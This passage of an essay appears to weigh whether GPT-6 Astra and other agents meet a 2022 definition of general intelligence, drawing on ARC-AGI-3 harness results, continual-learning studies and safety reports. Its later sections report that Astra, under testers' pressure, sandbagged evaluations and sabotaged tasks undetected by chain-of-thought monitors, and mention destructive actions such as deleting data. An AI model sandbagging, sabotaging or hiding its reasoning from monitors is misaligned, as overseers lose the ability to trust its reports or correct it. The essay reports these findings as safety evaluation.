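Four months later, the gap between models was much clearer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model, the highest as of 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

News reports often compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison without a warning. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

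### Why the two harnesses give different scores

Each move in a game is a separate request to the model, and a harness determines what the model receives from earlier requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on the test although it had finished much longer commercial games.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 squares, so at most 42 grids fit in that space, and some levels take a person about 50 moves.

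OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the software summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the Foundation's own runs of Astra in September showed an even larger effect. The Foundation's Provider Adapter uses the same two features.

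| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Using memory instead of repeated reasoning also saved time and tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. On the runs in which both harnesses solved a game, the adapter took less than a third of the time and used about half the tokens.

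Oddly, Astra's Standard score was higher with no reasoning effort than with a little. This may be because without private reasoning the model did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward, but the published scores aren't enough to tell whether that is the reason.

The human testers could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, and the adapter brings the model closer to their situation. As the Foundation explains it, the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and summarises a long history. These functions would be useful in almost any long job and don't give the model a strategy for a particular game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites researchers who warn that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, which is a poor description of this adapter.

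However, a harness can contain such strategies. A team at Duke University built one for a few public games, and in one variant of a familiar game it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In a game the team had not prepared for, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness. In the familiar game, the team had already supplied much of what the model lacked.

Because of such results, the Foundation said in its April paper that official scores would not use a harness. It now plans to publish scores with and without one, labelled with the test conditions. Chollet told The Decoder that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

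The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, because a common harness removes one difference between them. The 99.9% figure is more useful to a customer who would use Astra with its usual memory features. The value proposition is about what a whole system can do, so it gives a reason to exclude code that somebody wrote for the task after seeing it, but not memory that comes with the product.

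### Why ARC Prize does not infer AGI

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". The Foundation found that once a leading model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The Foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could solve the games.

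The "median human" comparison leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, so in some ways it sets a higher bar than the name suggests. OpenAI estimated from official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The lower of Astra's two scores, 62.7%, comes from the harder semi-private games, so even that may be better than most people would manage.

In other ways the comparison favours the machine. The testers earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, which gave them no reason to save moves, and they usually had about 20 minutes per game. They also cost much less. The Foundation paid them about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game.

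The Foundation's examples show how Astra could handle games it had never played. The model turned what it saw into its own compact notation, with coordinates for objects and an ordered list of changes to make. In another harness that let it run code, Astra met a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third for the patrols, then used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This is a small version of what Steunebrink and colleagues want from a machine that builds and revises its own models.

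The ARC Prize team calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had already said when the test was launched that a perfect score would not prove AGI, mainly because the games are narrow in scope. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each has a definite way to win. In a real factory, by contrast, grippers wear out, customers change their minds, and for some orders nobody is quite sure what a good result would be.

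It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games were to Astra's developers. The Foundation wants to measure what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, so it tries to discount systems prepared specifically for the test. But keeping the games secret doesn't rule out training on large numbers of imitations. The public games had been available for months, and the Foundation's announcement contains no audit of what OpenAI used in training. Making the private games different in kind from the public ones reduces this problem, but nobody has measured by how much.

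### Paid work and changes during a task

Games are very different from the useful work in the 2022 definition. Two other tests are closer to Nilsson's employment test. OpenAI's GDPval compares a system's work with that of professionals on tasks from paid occupations. The Remote Labor Index uses the kind of freelance projects that customers pay for online.

These tests hide the particular assignment from the system, but not the kind of work. A developer who knows that customers buy reports, drawings and videos can prepare for all of them. A high score would be good evidence of economic value but much weaker evidence that a system can handle work nobody expected. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on one of the tests, GDPval, which leaves open whether the model meets the standard of economically valuable work in the company's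 own definition.

OpenAI also reported results on practical computer work, which the AGI Society lists as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages measure something different from ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score, so averaging them would be a mistake. They do show that a system can score almost perfectly in unfamiliar games and still fail often at other tasks.

Gaia2, from Meta, tests agents in a simulated environment that keeps changing while they work. An agent might be arranging a meeting with several people when one of them writes that she can no longer come. Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, the environment can change between the agent's moves. This makes Gaia2 closer to the example of an order for pumps arriving while a lamp is half built, although the applications are simulated and the testers have written the interruptions beforehand.

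### The AGI Society's comparison

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests proposed over the years. It noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a level of evidence to support his claim.

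The Society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The proposals it lists date back to Turing's imitation game and include Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test and the anytime test. Another is a set of ten very different tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Astra had results relevant to some of these proposals, while others remained untried.

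The Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for. That evidence is a reasonable guide to what Astra can probably do, but it is not a test of Astra. The Society itself warns against mixing up systems. Around the time of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a more capable internal model's proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Astra helped to formalise and check the proof, but doesn't get credit for finding it.

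Bieger and colleagues thought it was futile to look for a single test, or even a standard set of tests, because adaptive systems have so many different uses. They wanted a theory of tasks that would let testers build a suitable test for each purpose. On that view, the lack of an accepted test for AGI matters less to a factory owner than the lack of a good way to choose pumps, mousetraps and obstacles that represent her future orders.

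### The tests against the five clauses

The clause about adapting without retraining has received the most attention. ARC-AGI-3 measures this ability fairly directly, at least within a game, because a model must learn the rules during play. The test doesn't return to an old game after several new ones, so it doesn't measure retention, one of the things Bieger and colleagues wanted to measure.

Work on Command is harder to find. In ARC-AGI-3, the system receives no orders and its goal is always to win. General Game Playing supplies a new goal with each set of rules, and Gaia2 changes the situation during a task. None of the tests interrupts one job to assign a very different one and then measures how much of its earlier knowledge the system reuses.

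All of the environments have limits that somebody designed. SAIL-ON loosened these limits by letting outsiders choose the surprises, and the tests of paid work use realistic assignments, but none of these tests puts a system in an ordinary workplace without controlling what happens there.

None of these tests has a separate score for safety or auditing. The Foundation reported seeing no attempt by Astra to break out of the closed environment where it ran code, but this didn't affect the result. The Foundation's staff could read the notes that Astra carried forward in the Standard harness. The model scored higher with the Provider Adapter, where it also relied on preserved reasoning that the Foundation couldn't see.

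In the table, "in part" means that a test includes some of what the clause requires.

| Test | Work on Command | Unconstrained environment | Adaptation without retraining | Safety constraints | Explanation and auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anytime intelligence test | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| General Game Playing and General Video Game AI | In part | No | In part | No | No |
| Animal-AI Olympics | No | No | In part | No | No |
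| SAIL-ON | In part | In part | Yes | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| GDPval and Remote Labor Index | In part | In part | No | No | No |
| Gaia2 | In part | No | In part | No | No |
| **Does any test fully measure the clause?** | **No** | **No** | **Yes, in limited settings** | **No** | **No** |

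## Whether present AI systems meet the definition

Existing tests don't measure most of the value proposition, so anyone who wants to know whether today's AI systems meet it has to combine narrower experiments with what companies disclose about their products. In 2022, Steunebrink and colleagues thought a general argument was enough to rule out deep learning, the method behind nearly all of these systems.

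### The argument against deployed networks

Deep learning produces a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on a huge set of numbers called weights, which developers adjust during training. The 2022 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers stop changing a network's weights when they deploy it.
2. A network whose weights don't change can't respond to changes in its task or surroundings.
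3. A system is generally intelligent only to the extent that it can respond to such changes.
4. A deployed network is therefore not generally intelligent.

Developers still keep the weights of leading models fixed. OpenAI lists fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) as "Not supported" for GPT-6 Astra, so a pump factory that rents Astra can't change the model's weights. OpenAI also offers snapshots, which let customers keep using one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent.

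A system with fixed weights can still respond to change, so the argument is weak where it claims otherwise. A fixed calculation can give different answers to different inputs, and a language model's input can include the latest order and a record of everything that has happened so far. Similarly, a computer can run a newly installed program without any change to its processor.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stateless from stateful systems. A stateless system chooses its response from the current problem alone, written π(x), while a stateful system also uses the history H of earlier problems and results, written π(x, H). The rule π can stay exactly the same while H grows. For example, once H includes a record that damp glue needs six minutes to set, the same weights can produce a plan with a longer wait.

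The argument works better against a network that cannot be told when its task changes. A program that sorts photographs of pumps into "good" and "faulty" takes only the photographs as input, so if a customer decides that scratches are acceptable, engineers must retrain it. The "digital twins" that Steunebrink and colleagues had in mind are often closer to this program than to a language model that reads instructions.

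### Learning from context

A language model can learn from its context, which is the text it receives with a request. If an engineer types in three of a factory's part codes with their meanings, the model may be able to work out a fourth. This learning does not require changing the model's weights, and it is lost when the text is removed. If the learning lasted, the model could decode the fourth code next month without seeing the examples again.

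Context is also limited in size. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI has tested Astra with contexts of up to one million tokens. A factory machine that read and wrote 2,000 tokens a minute would fill a one-million-token context in 500 minutes, a little more than one working shift. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, now has an experimental way around the limit, which keeps notes from one context to the next and can search earlier contexts for old requirements and test results.

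*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn from notes while its weights stay fixed. The agents served simulated bank customers and had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times. After an attempt, it could write a rule about what to do or avoid in that situation, and search these rules during later attempts.

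With the Mistral Large model, agents that learned only whether they had succeeded had a success rate 1.6 times that of agents without notes. For agents that also saw the correct solution after each failure, the rate was 2.6 times as high, and they solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agents without notes never solved. Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

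These agents met the same tasks again, so some of the improvement may come from remembering the answers. Such improvement is useful but is little evidence that the agents could handle unfamiliar tasks. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. Still, each model did better with notes that the other had written, so the notes contained more than the habits of the model that wrote them. A factory could therefore replace its model with a newer one and keep some of what the old one had learned.

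### Judging the model or the whole system

A model can remember last week's pumps only if it has a suitable harness that keeps notes. A buyer gets the model and harness together, so it is reasonable to judge the combination, as Asawa and colleagues do.

If the harness counts as part of the system, so does the work of the people who wrote it. In the bank experiment, the harness reminded the agent when to search its notes and worked out where its actions had differed from the correct ones. Engineers wrote these functions once and used them for all 97 tasks, which makes the functions closer to a general method of learning than to a pump-assembly program. But the harness needed the correct actions for its comparison, and in a real bank somebody would have to work those out after each failure, which is the kind of repeated labour the value proposition is supposed to remove.

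### New orders in the middle of a job

OpenAI's customers can now change a model's instructions while it is working. OpenAI calls this "mid-turn steering" and suggests using it for corrections and new requirements. According to OpenAI, when the software accepts a new instruction, it only adds it to a queue. The software first finishes the current piece of output and any work already under way in a tool that OpenAI hosts. That is quick enough for most office work, but a factory that needs to stop assembly immediately would still want an emergency switch that doesn't depend on the model.

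Accepting an instruction is easier than acting on it correctly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents as they used websites, including an online shop and a map. The user might add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. By default, the interruption came 60% of the way through the steps the agent had taken to answer the original request.

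The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 91 of the 165 tasks (about 55%) in which the user interrupted to add a requirement, and it achieved most of these successes within ten actions of the interruption. It completed only 22 when the researchers withheld the requirement but scored it as if it had received it, so it was clearly using the new information. This comparison doesn't show how much the interruption hurt performance, because the model didn't have the complete request from the start in either condition. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

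The interruptions were also less disruptive than an order for pumps would be to a factory making lamps, because they never made earlier progress useless. A half-built lamp may be of no use to a customer who wants a pump, and it gets in the way of building one. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) comes closer to the factory example. It studies agents that must leave one navigation task unfinished, carry out another, and then resume the first from wherever they have ended up. The paper reports no known earlier navigation benchmark that tests this systematically.

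A company video described in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also shows Astra doing several jobs at once. It formats a legal contract and builds a 3D game while handling other requests, such as booking a tennis court. Because the company chose which video to publish, this is evidence that Astra can do such work, but not of how often it succeeds.

### Open environments and long jobs

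Ordinary computer software is less artificial than a set of games because websites change and programs produce unexpected errors. Astra still often fails at practical computer work, and reliability matters more as jobs get longer. An agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly.

Most research also spares agents the lasting consequences of their mistakes. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that experimenters commonly divide an agent's life into episodes and return the agent to a controlled starting position after each one. A reset can replace materials the agent has used up or rescue it from a situation it couldn't have escaped. Nobody resets the bench in a factory, so if the machine glues a gripper to a tube,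 it has to deal with that before it can make another pump.

There is much less evidence about Astra in physical workplaces. The AGI Society lists established benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars among the measures of ability outside text. Other companies' robots and cars may do well on these benchmarks, but a system that drives safely and another that writes contracts do not count as one general system unless someone can give both jobs to the same machine.

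### Learning that carries over to the next task

Asawa and colleagues designed six long tasks in which an agent could do better by learning from experience. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names, such as "vrf" for whether a purchase is verified. An agent that remembers what it has worked out needs fewer searches for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

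To separate learning from existing ability, they ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems. The normalised gain is

(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context, averaged 25.4%.

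More elaborate memory systems mostly did worse. When the same model kept a notepad instead of the full history, its gain was 18.2%. Agents often held on to early mistakes even when feedback exposed them, and some lost most of their gains when conditions changed. These sequences contained only tens of problems, so keeping everything in context was practical. A factory that runs for years would need a way to choose what to keep. The models in the study are also older than Astra, and none of the systems updated its weights.

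Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave agents a series of programming repairs and found that memory could cause a kind of forgetting, because an instruction learned from one family of tasks could worsen performance on others. Similarly, the rule "tighten every screw fully" might be right for lamps but crack the plastic of a pump.

The proposed remedy is to store instructions separately for each family. Across 27 series of tasks, this raised average performance by 0.063 compared with a single shared memory, and by 0.055 compared with an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse, on average, than one that was never updated. Separate memories prevent this interference, but they could make useful knowledge harder to find. If the machine stores everything it learns about screws under "lamps", it may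 not find it when the order for pumps arrives.

Meinert and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for agents that do change their weights. An agent can seem stable because it has stopped learning, because it keeps practising every past task, or because it has a separate model for each task. An agent that has stopped learning can't adapt, and the other two methods need more and more storage or computation. They list ten properties that a lifelong learner should ideally have, including stable skills, limited use of memory and the ability to transfer knowledge. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent had all ten.

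### The cost of changing the weights

Tablan and colleagues note that updating a model's weights requires computing equipment, risks catastrophic forgetting, and means repeating safety checks after every update. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations to study models that predict when machines need maintenance. Industrial machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often impractical.

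Methods that learned each new configuration while preserving what the model knew about older ones cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. This is good evidence that a factory can reduce the cost of adapting a narrow model, but not evidence of Work on Command, because the model's job is always to predict maintenance.

Researchers are also trying to make language models update themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google Research presented in October 2026. The model holds new information in short-term memory while it is in use. During a scheduled "sleep", it accepts no input, moves the information into lasting weights and practises on examples it generates. When it learned to translate one new language after another, its performance on earlier languages hardly fell.

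The Google design resembles the machine that can learn to build pumps but has to go offline overnight. Its advantage is that its short-term memory could let it start on the pumps the same day and use the night only to make the knowledge last. It still has to go offline, and people still set the rules for training.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more radical experiment. Researchers gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, some practice maths problems and software for testing changes, but switched off the usual training tools. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, but it withdrew its edit in five of eight reported sessions. Each session began from the original weights, so the improvements didn't build on one another. The work had not been peer reviewed, and the researchers want a person to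 approve every model altered in this way, which would again require human labour.

Updating a model's weights might not replace keeping notes, even if it took little compute. According to Inc. Russia, a method from Georgia Tech improved models' answers about invented future events, but the updated models sometimes recalled exact figures less well, and searching a database still worked better for those. A factory machine might do best with general knowledge of glue in its weights and this week's setting times in a file.

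### Staying within limits

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting safety boundaries and keeping to the work and access its users have authorised. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also much less likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting data, in realistic computer environments.

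These are the company's own tests, and halving the number of flags doesn't show that the remaining number is acceptable. Even if none of the 54,000 tasks had involved a serious breach, the true rate could still have been about one in 18,000, by the same formula that applies to a robot arm near a walkway.

The tests also apply only to this version of Astra. A successor would need its own tests, because new training could change how it behaves.

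### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An inspector who wants to know why a machine chose a particular seal could start by reading it, but this method is becoming less dependable. Astra's model card, quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor the model's behaviour through its reasoning.

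OpenAI found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. Testers had mostly instructed it to do these things, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. The results don't show that Astra usually deceives people, but they do mean that a harmless-looking explanation is weaker evidence of harmless behavior than it was with GPT-5.6 Sol.

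Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which information passes through the same parts of a network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

A record of actions doesn't depend on the model's explanations. A factory can store every order and every movement of the arm, and it can also read an agent's notes. If a note gives the wrong setting time for damp glue, an inspector can find and correct the mistake, which would be far harder if the information were spread over billions of weights. An agent with fixed weights and readable notes may therefore be easier to audit than one that learns by changing its weights, even if it learns less well.

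### Holon and semantically closed learning

Steunebrink and colleagues designed their system, Holon, to avoid the limitations they saw in deployed networks. In a method they call "semantically closed learning", Holon learns a compressed description of its surroundings, which works like a small language made for the job. It also learns to interpret this language to make predictions and control its actions, and to express new observations in it.

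A part of the system called the interpreter applies the description to predict what will happen next. When a prediction is wrong, the system makes a "repair", changing the interpreter's state according to the difference between the prediction and what happened. If the description implies that glue always holds after four minutes, a pump that leaks on a damp day would trigger a repair. The system might change the number of minutes or introduce a new distinction between damp and dry glue.

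They think this second option sets Holon apart from backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. A repair can combine numerical changes with changes to symbols, and can apply at any level of the description. Holon also gives each quantity a type, as physics distinguishes time from electric charge, so it can rule out meaningless combinations. Because it can examine its own description, it should be able to reject a bad plan without trying it. Steunebrink and colleagues don't believe learning mainly from samples can ever cover all the rare events in the real world.

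This design also makes their objection to fixed weights harder to defend. Unless Holon can rewrite its rule for making repairs, that rule is a fixed procedure too, and the same objection could disqualify Holon. Both Holon and a language model with notes combine a procedure with a store of knowledge that can change. The more important differences are how much the store can express and how reliably the system uses it. Holon may use its store more reliably, since a repair should affect every later prediction that depends on it, while a language-model agent may never look up the relevant note.

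The 2022 paper reports no tasks, success rates or comparisons with other systems that could confirm this, though it refers readers to a book for a description of a working version. Its statement that Holon "delivers" the five clauses is therefore a claim about a design. So far there is better evidence for language-model agents, although nobody built them to satisfy the value proposition.

Neural networks may also be able to make something like repairs. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model by Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and others that adjusts during planning if its surroundings differ from what it predicted, for example if an object is lighter.

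### The September 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Greg Brockman said people might eventually look back on this period as when AGI was created, possibly with Astra. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World, he had said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected the first AGI to be "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks and poor at some simple ones.

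Within days, Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. An agent could meet that standard by succeeding once at a familiar kind of project, even if it could not take on new kinds of work.

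TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out Huang's commercial interest in the claim. Huang said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's systems, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. OpenAI has an interest too. These interests are a good reason to ask both for evidence, but they don't make either wrong.

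In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Australian specialists disputed OpenAI's announcement. In answer to Huang, Gary Marcus referred to the ten-task test he had devised with Miles Brundage, which at least gives the disagreement a definite standard. Marcus had long argued that language models often fail on tasks unlike those in their training. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence against a sweeping version of this view, but the games are too limited to refute it.

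Neither Brockman nor Huang was using the 2022 definition. By that definition, the evidence supports something more modest than their claims:

| Clause | Verdict on current language-model agents | Evidence that is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Work on Command | Partly met | Success when a very different job interrupts the current one, with measured reuse of earlier knowledge |
| Unconstrained environments | Partly met on computers; unmeasured for Astra in physical workplaces | Long periods of work in ordinary places that nobody resets |
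| Adaptation without retraining | Partly met | Lasting improvement across many new kinds of task, without people supplying the answers |
| Safety constraints | Partly met, according to OpenAI's own tests of Astra | Independent measurements of how often a system breaks its users' own limits |
| Explanation and auditing | Partly met for records of actions; getting worse for written reasoning | Proof that explanations match the real causes of a system's decisions |

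These verdicts don't prove that Astra lacks general intelligence, because under the value proposition, a system can have it without meeting every clause. If generality is instead the capacity for Work on Command, Astra already has some, and researchers still have to find out how much.
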